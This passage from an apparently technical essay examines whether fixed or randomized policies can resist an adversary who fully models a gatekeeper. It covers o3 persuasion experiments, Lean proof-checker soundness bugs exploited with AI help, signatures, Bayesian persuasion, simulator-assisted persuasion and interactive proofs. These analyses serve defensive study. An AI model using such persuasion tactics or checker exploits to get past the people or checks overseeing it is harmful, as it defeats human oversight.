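Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated persuasive skill from knowledge of the listener more directly in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing facts about the policies. The target likes some of the policies' effects and dislikes others, and initially knows only some of the facts. The persuader has to reveal the facts that favour its own policy, given what the target values, and hold back those that would favour another. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the others it had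 to ask or guess.

The first target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts justified it. The researchers then used people who role-played someone with assigned values, and finally people who acted on their own values. The table gives the success rates of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and of human persuaders.

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | Human, target's mind hidden | Human, target's mind shown |
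|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the rational program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It revealed far more facts and asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did. The same approach worked well on people. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and won about half of them. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the rational program in only 2% of those games.

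People may have been easier to persuade partly because they cooperated. They volunteered information, and when two policies looked equally good to them, they may have chosen the one the persuader wanted, while the program kept its first choice. With assigned values, people almost never chose a worse policy than the program would have chosen from the same facts, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. Many of the persuader's wins therefore did not lead the target to a wrong decision.

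The last row of the table suggests that knowing about the target can help a skilled persuader a lot, since o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the person's relevant beliefs and values. This result comes from only 41 games, and the difference is not statistically significant if the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. Personalization may have had only a tiny effect in the political experiments because of the kind of information used. Age and party are little help in predicting which argument will move a person, while o3 saw the target's answers to questions about the effects at stake. If this explanation is right, the small benefit from today's personal data is weak evidence of how much a full model would help.

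### Whether a brain can be copied

Modelling a person more accurately requires better information about them, and Aaronson asks whether physics allows anyone to get enough. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The theorem would not matter if a person's decisions depended only on large and stable features of the brain, such as which nerve cells are connected and how strongly. A scanner could in principle record those features without the quantum details, just as an engineer can copy a computer's memory without knowing the state of every electron.

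Whether a nerve cell fires depends on membrane channels small enough for molecular events to affect. If these events sometimes change a person's decision, a copy of the brain that leaves them out will sometimes decide differently from the original. Aaronson regards whether they do as an open empirical question, and his argument doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer.

Aaronson is interested in a kind of unpredictability that goes beyond ordinary randomness. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the odds precisely, and a predictor who knew the odds of each of a person's choices would still have a complete statistical model of that person. Aaronson therefore considers the more speculative possibility that some of the details that influence those choices trace back to the initial state of the universe, and that nobody could assign them objective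 probabilities.

One reply is that a persuader doesn't need a perfect copy. Dorst's point about devices that tolerate small errors applies here, and Aaronson accepts that people are often predictable in practice. Suppose a gatekeeper's response to a certain message is reversed one time in twenty by details that no scanner can capture. If a simulated gatekeeper without those details opens the gate when given the message, the real one will do so 95% of the time.

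The adversary also chooses the message. It can simulate each message many times, varying the details it doesn't know, and send one that succeeds in almost every run. Microscopic events are most likely to change a finely balanced decision, so they would protect the gatekeeper only if every message that could open the gate left the decision finely balanced. No one has shown that human decisions are like this.

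Present-day models face much larger obstacles. Digital twins fail to distinguish people even on ordinary survey questions, and quantum details are unlikely to explain that failure. People also change for everyday reasons. If people in the Twin-2K-500 data match their own earlier answers with a consistency of only about 0.82, a perfect copy of someone made a few weeks ago would already be somewhat out of date.

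## Fixed policies that survive full knowledge

An adversary with a perfect copy of the gatekeeper still needs a message that works. For some fixed policies that respond to good reasons and keep nothing secret, no such message exists, or nobody could find one in a reasonable time. The claim that full knowledge defeats every fixed policy is therefore false, even for policies that respond to reasons. But each of these policies has a tradeoff that prevents a person or a general-purpose AI system from simply adopting it.

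### Rules that make no errors

Suppose the gatekeeper opens only for a message that contains a formal proof of some statement, such as that an enclosed program never deletes a file. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The gatekeeper checks each line in order and rejects the proof if one fails. If the proof system is sound, meaning that its axioms are true and its rules lead only from true statements to true statements, then every line of an accepted proof is true, including the last.

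No input will make the proof checker accept a false statement, even if the adversary knows the rules, runs the checker as often as it likes and writes a proof a million lines long. The adversary can search forever without finding an input that works. The policy is still responsive, because the checker accepts every valid proof.

Diagonalization fails against the checker too. A sender could submit a program that does harm if the gatekeeper decides to release it, along with a supposed proof that it is harmless. If the proof were valid, the gatekeeper would release the program, the program would do harm, and a sound system would have proved something false. The proof is therefore invalid, and the gatekeeper rejects the program. The rejected program would have done no harm, but the gatekeeper has still followed its policy of releasing only programs that come with a valid proof.

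Perfect play in a game is safe for a similar reason. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the opponent moves first, the defender can always win by answering one match with three, two with two, and three with one. Each round removes four matches, so the defender takes the last match in the fifth round, even if the opponent knows the policy in advance.

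Many games have a fixed policy that survives an opponent's full knowledge of it. If the players move in turn, hide nothing, use no dice and must finish eventually, working backwards from the final positions gives a deterministic policy that guarantees the best result the starting position allows. Go meets these conditions under rules that forbid endless repetition. KataGo is therefore vulnerable to the ring attack because its policy is imperfect, not because it is fixed. Nobody can compute the perfect policy for full-sized Go. The guard with two doors, however, has no safe deterministic policy, because he must choose a door before he sees the burglar's move.

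However, these rules cover only questions that someone can state exactly. There is no formal proof that a fire is burning behind the gate or that a messenger is honest.

### Bugs in the checker

A sound rule also needs a program that applies it correctly. Lean is a system for writing formal proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking suspicious proofs.

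Lean's notes from 28 July, six days later, describe a more serious bug that worked even against comparator. A post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

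An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers have since fixed. Few invalid proofs would get past both checkers by chance, so a second checker helps more against accidental errors than against an adversary, who chooses proofs deliberately.

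Other failures occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a very short proof of that theorem as correct because of a flaw in a function that cuts up strings. In April 2026, a post on kirancodes.me described attacks on lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof of correctness, that used two flaws in code the proof did not cover. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and the other flaw let an attacker make lean-zip itself stop working.

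A defender who relies on a checker therefore also relies on its programmers. Still, a checker's flaws should be easier to fix than a Go program's, because its kernel is small and has an exact specification. Its developers know what a correct version would do, whereas nobody can write down what a perfect Go program would play in every position.

### Errors that nobody can find

A policy can also survive if inputs that would defeat it exist but take too long to find. A gatekeeper who opens for a password doesn't qualify, because the adversary can read the password in the full model. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The gatekeeper's commander has a secret signing key, and the gatekeeper has a matching verification key that anyone may see. The commander's computer signs an order by combining it with the signing key to produce a short string of bits. The gatekeeper checks the order and the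 string against the verification key, using a fixed calculation that involves no secret.

If every order has one valid 256-bit signature, an adversary could in principle forge it by trying all 2^256 strings on a copy of the gatekeeper until one passed. As with a password, a wrong guess doesn't show which strings are closer to the right one. At a trillion strings a second, trying them all would take more than 10^47 times the age of the universe. For a 64-bit signature, it would take only seven months.

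The security of digital signatures depends on the unproven assumption that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures in several widely used schemes. The commander must also keep the signing key secret, so the protection fails if the adversary has a full model of the commander's computer as well as the gatekeeper.

Requiring a signature makes the gatekeeper a good deal less responsive. The signature shows who approved an order but not whether the order is wise, and a persuader who can't forge it may try to persuade the commander instead.

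Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, carry the idea over to classifiers. They start with any classifier that is usually right but has adversarial examples, then change the task. Whoever produces the data signs each input with a fresh key, and attaches both the signature and the verification key. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it is valid, the classifier gives the same answer as the old one, and otherwise it reports tampering. An attacker who may change only a limited number of bits has these options:

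- Change the signature and leave the original input alone. The classifier then gives the same answer as before or reports tampering, so the attacker gains nothing.
- Change the original input slightly and forge a signature for the result. This is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.
- Substitute a verification key whose signing key the attacker knows. An error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that small changes can't turn it into another key.

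Suppose the old classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and a small change could fool it on 90% of them. Against an attacker with realistic computing power, the new classifier's error rate stays at about 1%. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still fool it at least 90% of the time by finding the harmful change and trying every possible signature. The classifier contains no secret, so an attacker gains little by knowing exactly how it works.

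Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always answer, as a car must when it sees a traffic sign. The correct label is 1 if an input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't, and each input contains many copies of its signature. An attacker who can make only a limited number of changes can't spoil every copy, so the classifier still labels signed inputs correctly. But changing a 0 to a 1 takes only one forged signature, which an attacker with unlimited computing power can find. Since half the inputs are zeros, such an attacker can reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the same as random guessing.

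They also prove a converse. If a classifier resists realistic attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and the data are easy to generate, then there are puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but infeasible to find. The puzzle is to find a small change that fools the classifier. The protection therefore has to rest on an assumption, because an unconditional proof that it works would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

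*Computational Concentration of Measure* showed that an attacker can find nearby errors efficiently when the parts of an input are independent. The two results are compatible, because a signature depends on the whole input it signs. But photographs and arguments don't come with signatures that certify their true meaning, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks can have similar protection. Every defence in the Go experiments failed, which is discouraging.

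### A judge who can't lose on average

A judge can't ask for a formal proof of guilt, and a signature doesn't show whether a witness is right. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a listener who has to weigh uncertain evidence from someone with an interest in the outcome. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can design the investigation as he likes, but the judge knows the design and he must report the result honestly.

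With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
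| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge is exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty. Convicting and acquitting are then equally good by her standard, and by assumption she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation for this outcome.

The prosecutor's evidence doesn't make her decisions less accurate on average. With no evidence, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. But her 30 mistakes are now innocent people going to prison instead of guilty people going free.

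The same holds for any set of messages. Write P(*s*) for the probability of message *s*, and E[*u*(*a*) | *s*] for the average score of action *a* after that message. Then

sum over *s* of P(*s*) × max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *s*] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*)].

On the left, the judge picks the best action after each message. On the right, she picks one action and keeps to it whatever she hears. She can't do worse by choosing separately after each message, because she could always choose the same action each time.

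If the judge regards convicting the innocent as the worse mistake, she will demand more certainty, which limits the prosecutor. Her beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the 30% she started with, so if she convicts only when she is at least *t* sure of guilt, she can convict in at most 0.3/*t* of cases.

| Certainty required | Most convictions possible | Innocent people convicted |
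|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 95% | 31.6% | 1.6% |

The last column is a share of all defendants. A gatekeeper who knows that one messenger in a thousand has a good reason, and who opens only when at least 95% sure, will open for at most about 1.05 messengers in a thousand. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their sender gains at least as much as he could in other communication games, including those where he can lie freely, so the limit doesn't depend on the prosecutor having to be honest.

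The judge's protection still depends on her knowledge and skill. If she believes the prosecutor reports honestly when in fact he always reports guilt, she convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time. The rational program had a milder form of this weakness, and o3 could often persuade it by choosing which facts to reveal.

A judge who knows how far to trust the prosecutor is safe again. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers senders who can sometimes replace the official message with one of their own. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor can do this 10% of the time. After the investigation described above, a report of guilt leaves her only 47% sure, so she acquits. To win any convictions, he needs a more honest investigation. If he can replace the report more than three times in seven, even a perfect investigation won't persuade her.

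The judge must also update exactly by Bayes' rule. If she does, even a prosecutor who fully knows her policy can't make her less accurate than she would be without him, but he can if she is biased. For example, against the judge described earlier who neglects prior beliefs (α = 0.5), he can use an investigation that points to guilt for about 65% of innocent defendants. She then convicts 76% of all defendants and is right only 54% of the time, compared with 70% if she hears nothing.

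An ideal Bayesian listener already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so an argument that brings no new evidence can't change its mind. No person or computer can be this listener outside simple cases. Real listeners need arguments because they haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, and a persuader can take advantage of that.

### What a simulator adds against this listener

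In the prosecutor's example, the sender knows the judge's beliefs. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender who doesn't know the listener's beliefs but can first query a simulator of the listener. Listeners have private information that makes some more sceptical than others. In each query, the sender specifies a rule for choosing messages and one of the messages, and the simulator returns whether this listener would act on that message. The sender then commits to a rule, and the real listener sees that rule.

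Because the listeners can be ranked from most to least sceptical, the sender learns from each answer which side of some threshold this listener is on. He can therefore identify the listener's type by binary search. Ten queries are enough to pick out one type among a thousand, far fewer than the millions of trials that a blind search for a rare message might need.

Harris and colleagues give an example with five types of listener, who must decide whether to act and should do so only if a product is good. The types initially put the probability that it is good at 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and they make up 20%, 1%, 39%, 20% and 20% of listeners respectively. The table gives the results if these beliefs are accurate and the sender uses his queries as well as possible.

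| Sender's information | Listeners who act | Listeners who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 39.6% | 84.5% |
| One query | 48.1% | 80.0% |
| Two queries | 56.1% | 72.0% |
| Listener's type known | 56.2% | 71.9% |

With no message, 71.9% of listeners would decide correctly. A sender who knows nothing about the individual listener has to provide evidence strong enough to persuade fairly sceptical listeners, and the less sceptical ones benefit from it. Once he knows each listener's type, he can give them the weakest evidence that will persuade them. The simulator lets him take away everything the listener would have gained from the conversation, but he can't leave the listener worse off than if he had said nothing.

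The sender loses little here if his simulator is inexact. If it may be slightly wrong about the listener's scepticism, he can aim his evidence at a slightly more sceptical listener, and his success falls only gradually as the errors grow. In the search for a one-in-a-million message, by contrast, even a rare false alarm ruins the result. For the listener to do worse than he would with no message, one of the model's assumptions must fail. For example, he might not know how the sender chooses messages.

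### Refusing to be convinced

People who can't calculate like the ideal judge can still use one of her conclusions. A convincing argument should move a listener only to the extent that true claims come with convincing arguments more often than false ones do. If nine in ten true claims have one and only three in ten false claims do, hearing one triples the odds that the claim is true. But a persuader who can search a simulation of the listener may be able to find a convincing argument for nine in ten false claims as well. Hearing one then doesn't change the odds, so the listener should ignore how convincing the argument feels.

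The blogger Scott Alexander described this policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other eccentric historians. Their theories seemed just as well proved but contradicted one another, so he could not rely on feeling convinced in this field. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone offers him a brilliant argument against it, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind, because "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

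Alexander uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should use it much more widely, because otherwise any politician, dishonest businessman or smooth-talking partner could talk them into anything. The policy is less extreme than never opening the gate, since a gatekeeper could still accept signed orders and refuse only to hear arguments for accepting an unsigned one today.

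Such a gatekeeper will turn away a messenger who truthfully explains that the commander is dead and the building is on fire. Alexander acknowledges a similar drawback for society. People who still take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. The policy protects whatever a person already believes, true or not, and Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

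The policy also has weaknesses against an adversary with a full model. The adversary can mislead someone who trusts archaeologists by misleading the archaeologists. A person also has to decide which arguments to ignore. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, so an adversary who knew which ones could look for an argument within them. To remove that weakness, he would need to choose those subjects by a rule that arguments can't influence.

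### When a fixed policy survives

A fixed policy can withstand an adversary who knows all of it if at least one of these conditions holds:

- No input produces the wrong response that the adversary wants. The defender needs an exact rule for the right response, or a refusal that its standard never counts as a serious error, and a program that carries out the rule without bugs.
- Such inputs exist, but finding one takes more computation than the adversary has. The defender needs a problem with no known shortcut, and any secret that would solve it must lie outside what the adversary has modelled.
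- Whatever messages the adversary sends, the defender does at least as well on average as it would with none. The defender has to know how the messages are chosen and draw the right conclusions from them. It may still be wrong in many individual cases.

Adding a second rule to a safe policy can remove its protection. Suppose a gatekeeper opens for a signed order, and also for anyone who makes a strong enough case that there is an emergency. Any error in the second rule is now an error in the whole policy, so an adversary with a full model will not try to forge the signature and will instead search for a convincing emergency. The gatekeeper's safety then depends on how well it can judge an argument that the adversary has already tested on a copy of it. Dropping the second rule would prevent this attack, but the gatekeeper would then fail people in real emergencies who have no signed order.

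## Randomizing the policy

A gatekeeper can make its response depend partly on chance, so that an adversary who knows its program and the odds, but not the next random outcome, can't be sure that a message will work. This can provide a lot of protection, but how much depends on the kind of decision and on whether the policies the gatekeeper chooses among have different weaknesses.

### Matching pennies and the value of a game

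In matching pennies, a defender and an adversary each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. The defender wins a penny if the choices match, and the adversary wins one if they differ. If the defender follows a deterministic rule, however complicated, an adversary with a full model of the defender can run the rule, play the opposite and win every round. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin, it wins half the rounds on average, whatever the adversary does.

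A fair coin isn't always the best choice. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. A burglar can steal goods worth 3 through the front door or 1 through the back, but nothing through the door the guard is watching. If the guard watches the front with probability *p*, the burglar's expected gain is 3(1 − *p*) at the front and *p* at the back. A burglar who knows *p* picks the door with the larger expected gain.

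| Guard's policy | Burglar's best door | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch the back | Front | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin | Front | 1.5 |
| Always watch the front | Back | 1 |
| Watch the front three times in four | Either | 0.75 |

The guard can't reduce the burglar's expected gain below 0.75, because a burglar who picks the front door one time in four gains that much on average whichever door the guard watches.

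John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a balance point. His minimax theorem covers two players who each have a finite number of options, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Write *P* for a lottery over the defender's options, *Q* for a lottery over the adversary's, and *u* for the defender's average score. Then

max over *P* of min over *Q* of *u*(*P*, *Q*) = min over *Q* of max over *P* of *u*(*P*, *Q*).

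This common number is the value of the game. The defender can announce its lottery in advance and still secure the value, because knowing the odds doesn't help the adversary push the score lower. Without lotteries, the two sides of the equation can differ. In matching pennies, they are −1 and +1, but lotteries make both 0.

The value that the theorem guarantees may still be bad for the defender. Checking one of ten control questions at random stops most liars who can fake only one answer, but if a liar could fake nine, even the best random policy would let them in nine times in ten.

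A human gatekeeper would also need a real coin or die. In laboratory games, people who try to act randomly switch between heads and tails too often, so an opponent who notices can predict them better than chance.

### When each side predicts the other

A gatekeeper might also try to model the persuader. If two deterministic programs play matching pennies and each has the other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because one of them must lose, and the loser would have chosen differently if it had predicted the other's choice. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends.

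*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the programs predict probabilities instead of actions. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. The paper's oracle takes a program *M* and a number *p*, and reports whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is above or below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. *M* may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

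Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer "above" and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is one half, which the oracle produces by choosing its answer with a fair coin flip.

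Swapping 0 and 1 changes every definite response, as diagonalization requires. But the swap turns a program that outputs 1 with probability *x* into one that outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. These probabilities are equal when *x* is one half, and this fixed point blocks the argument.

The players in matching pennies can use the oracle to find out which choice wins more often. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads more than half the time. The matcher then always plays heads, so the mismatcher should always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if the mismatcher plays heads less than half the time. The mismatcher must therefore play heads exactly half the time. So must the matcher, since otherwise one choice would be better for the mismatcher, who would always play it.

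Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. These players can both finish their calculations, unlike Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider, because each learns only the other's odds. The oracle tosses a new coin for each call, so asking it the other player's question doesn't reveal how that player's coin will land.

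No ordinary program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct a game whose Nash equilibrium gives the answers to a finite set of questions, if the questions refer only to one another and the number of oracle calls is limited. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to limit-computable strategies, which a program can approach by repeatedly revising its answer, though it may never be possible to tell how close the answer is to the right one. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

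### A thousand predictions

Suppose a predictor has to guess one bit in each of 1,000 rounds. In each round, the adversary computes the probability of each guess, then chooses the bit before the predictor randomly draws its guess. If the predictor is deterministic, the adversary can make it wrong all 1,000 times, as in Legg's construction.

Exactly one of two simple policies, "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", is wrong in each round, so their errors add up to 1,000 and the better one makes at most 500. The deterministic predictor therefore makes at least 500 more errors than a policy that learns nothing. This difference is called regret.

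A method called randomized weighted majority does far better. It starts with *N* simple policies, gives each a weight of 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the policies at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copy its guess.
2. When the true bit appears, multiply the weight of every policy that guessed wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

To see why this works, let *pₜ* be the share of the total weight that belongs to policies that are wrong in round *t*. This is also the predictor's chance of an error in that round. The second step multiplies the total weight by 1 − *pₜ* + *pₜ* e^(−η), and by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−η*pₜ* + η²/8). Let *L* be the sum of all the *pₜ*, which is the predictor's expected number of errors. After *T* rounds, the total weight is at most

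*N* e^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8).

If the best of the simple policies makes *L** errors, its final weight is e^(−η*L**), which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L* ≤ *L** + (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*). The regret is then at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2). With 1,000 rounds and two policies, this is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 19. The predictor's expected number of errors is therefore at most about 519, instead of 1,000.

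The adversary gains nothing from seeing the predictor's past coin flips, because the weights depend only on the past bits, which it already knows. But no predictor can do much better than this. If the adversary picks every bit with a fair coin, any predictor makes 500 errors on average, while the better of the two constant guesses, which we can identify only afterwards, makes about 487.

The bound also grows slowly with the number of policies. A gatekeeper who follows 1,000 advisers in this way over 1,000 decisions expects at most about 59 more errors than the best of them. This guarantee is weak if even the best adviser is easy to fool. The gatekeeper also has to survive its early mistakes and learn after each decision which advisers were wrong.

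### A listener who asks random questions

Interactive proofs precisely model an all-powerful persuader facing a limited listener. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar system that year. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a mathematical claim is true. The verifier can ask questions, but its computing time may grow only polynomially with the length of the claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

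If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can work out all the verifier's questions in advance and send the whole conversation as a single document. The verifier would check that the questions are the ones it would have asked and that the answers satisfy it, so the conversation adds nothing to a written proof. The verifier can therefore check only claims in the class NP, meaning those with written proofs short enough for it to read and check.

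A verifier that tosses coins can probably check far more. Adi Shamir proved that it can check every claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends after a limited number of moves. A written proof might need a reply to every possible line of play, making it far too long to read. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

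A well-known protocol concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests this as follows:

1. It secretly picks one of the graphs with a fair coin.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
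3. It asks which graph it started from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was shuffled. For example, one graph might be a chain of four points and the other a star with three points joined to a central one. Only the star has a point with three lines, and shuffling the labels doesn't hide that. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A lying prover's chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

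The prover can't improve these odds through greater intelligence or by running a perfect simulation of the verifier as often as it likes, because the message it receives contains no information about which graph the verifier picked.

### Why the coins may be public once tossed

In the graph protocol, the verifier has to hide its coin flip until the prover answers. Other protocols let the prover see each flip immediately, provided the prover has already committed to an answer that the flip will test. The method behind Shamir's theorem works this way.

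Suppose a prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of truth values, when it is true for only three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression *x* + *y* − *xy* is 1 when at least one of the two is true and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all four combinations is 3. The verifier wants to check the claimed total of 4 without adding up all the terms. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count.

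1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y*, written as a straight line in *x*. The true line is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it has to send a false line, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier draws a number *r* from 0 to 100 and announces it. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line has the correct value at *r* with a probability of at most 1 in 101. Otherwise the prover now has to defend the false value 2*r* + 1.
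3. The prover sends a line in *y* for the case *x* = *r*. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 2*r* + 1, so this line is false as well.
4. The verifier draws another number *s* and calculates *r* + *s* − *rs* itself. The false line passes this check with a probability of at most 1 in 101.

The lie succeeds less than 2% of the time with the prime 101, and about twice in a billion tries with a prime near a billion. Seeing *r* doesn't help the prover, because it has already sent the line being tested. If it had known *r* in advance, it could have sent a false line that gave the correct value at *r*. For a formula with 100 variables, the same method takes 100 rounds, while adding up every case would take 2^100 steps.

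Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any verifier with hidden coins can be replaced by one with public coins, adding at most two rounds. For the graph problem, the public version relies on counting. If two graphs with *n* points have no symmetries, relabelling their points produces *n*! different graphs when they are isomorphic and 2*n*! when they aren't. The verifier announces a random test that each of these graphs passes with probability 1/(4*n*!), and asks the prover for one that passes, along with the relabelling that produces it. The prover can find one at most 25% of the time if the graphs are isomorphic and at least 37.5% of the time if they aren't, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test many times.

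Randomness probably helps a verifier much less when the conversation is short. Under assumptions that many complexity theorists find plausible, interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds cover no more claims than NP. Covering all of PSPACE seems to require the number of rounds to grow with the size of the problem.

These protocols keep the listener's risk small no matter how capable the persuader is, but like formal proofs, they cover only claims that someone can state exactly. For other claims, the gatekeeper can still apply the same principle by making a witness commit to a story and then choosing at random which detail to check.

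### The dispute over randomized classifiers

It is less clear that randomizing helps with classifiers. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study a game in which an adversary makes small changes to inputs and is penalized for them. They prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because whenever the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes better. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers, with one chosen at random for each input, does better against its best attack than the deterministic classifier does against its own.

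One randomized defense chooses at random between a classifier and a second classifier that is the best response to the strongest attack on the first. The two tend to have different weaknesses, so an attack on one often fails against the other. In a small example, an adversary can succeed on eight points. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, reduces this to seven, and mixing reduces the average to 6.5.

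Under attack, their mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Without an attack, it was slightly less accurate than adversarial training alone (80% against 83%). These figures may be too favourable. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found mixtures of this type more vulnerable than first claimed.

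Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove an apparently opposite result in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. For any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well against an adversary who faces no penalty for attacking.

A gatekeeper with ten rulebooks can either pick one at random or open the gate whenever a message passes at least *k* of the ten. If a liar's best message passes *m* of them, picking a rulebook at random lets the liar in with probability *m*/10. If the gatekeeper instead picks *k* at random from 1 to 10 and announces it, the liar sends the same message and gets in when *k* is at most *m*, which also has probability *m*/10. The two methods are equally likely to turn away an honest messenger whose message the adversary has garbled. Picking *k* at random therefore gives the same average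 error as picking a rulebook at random, and at least one fixed value of *k* must do as well as that average.

The two results are compatible partly because the voting policy may be a kind of classifier that the defender can't build or train directly. If the defender has to choose from a limited set, such as classifiers that make a single straight cut, mixing can help. In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best straight cut has an error rate of one third under attack, while an equal mixture of two such cuts lowers it to one quarter.

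Randomizing can also be worthwhile when attacking reduces the adversary's payoff, even if the defender is free to use any deterministic rule. For example, if an attempt subtracts 0.3 from the payoff and a success adds 1, an attack that works 30% of the time against a randomized policy gives the adversary no expected gain. Against a deterministic voting rule, the adversary can calculate whether the attack will work and attempt it only when it will.

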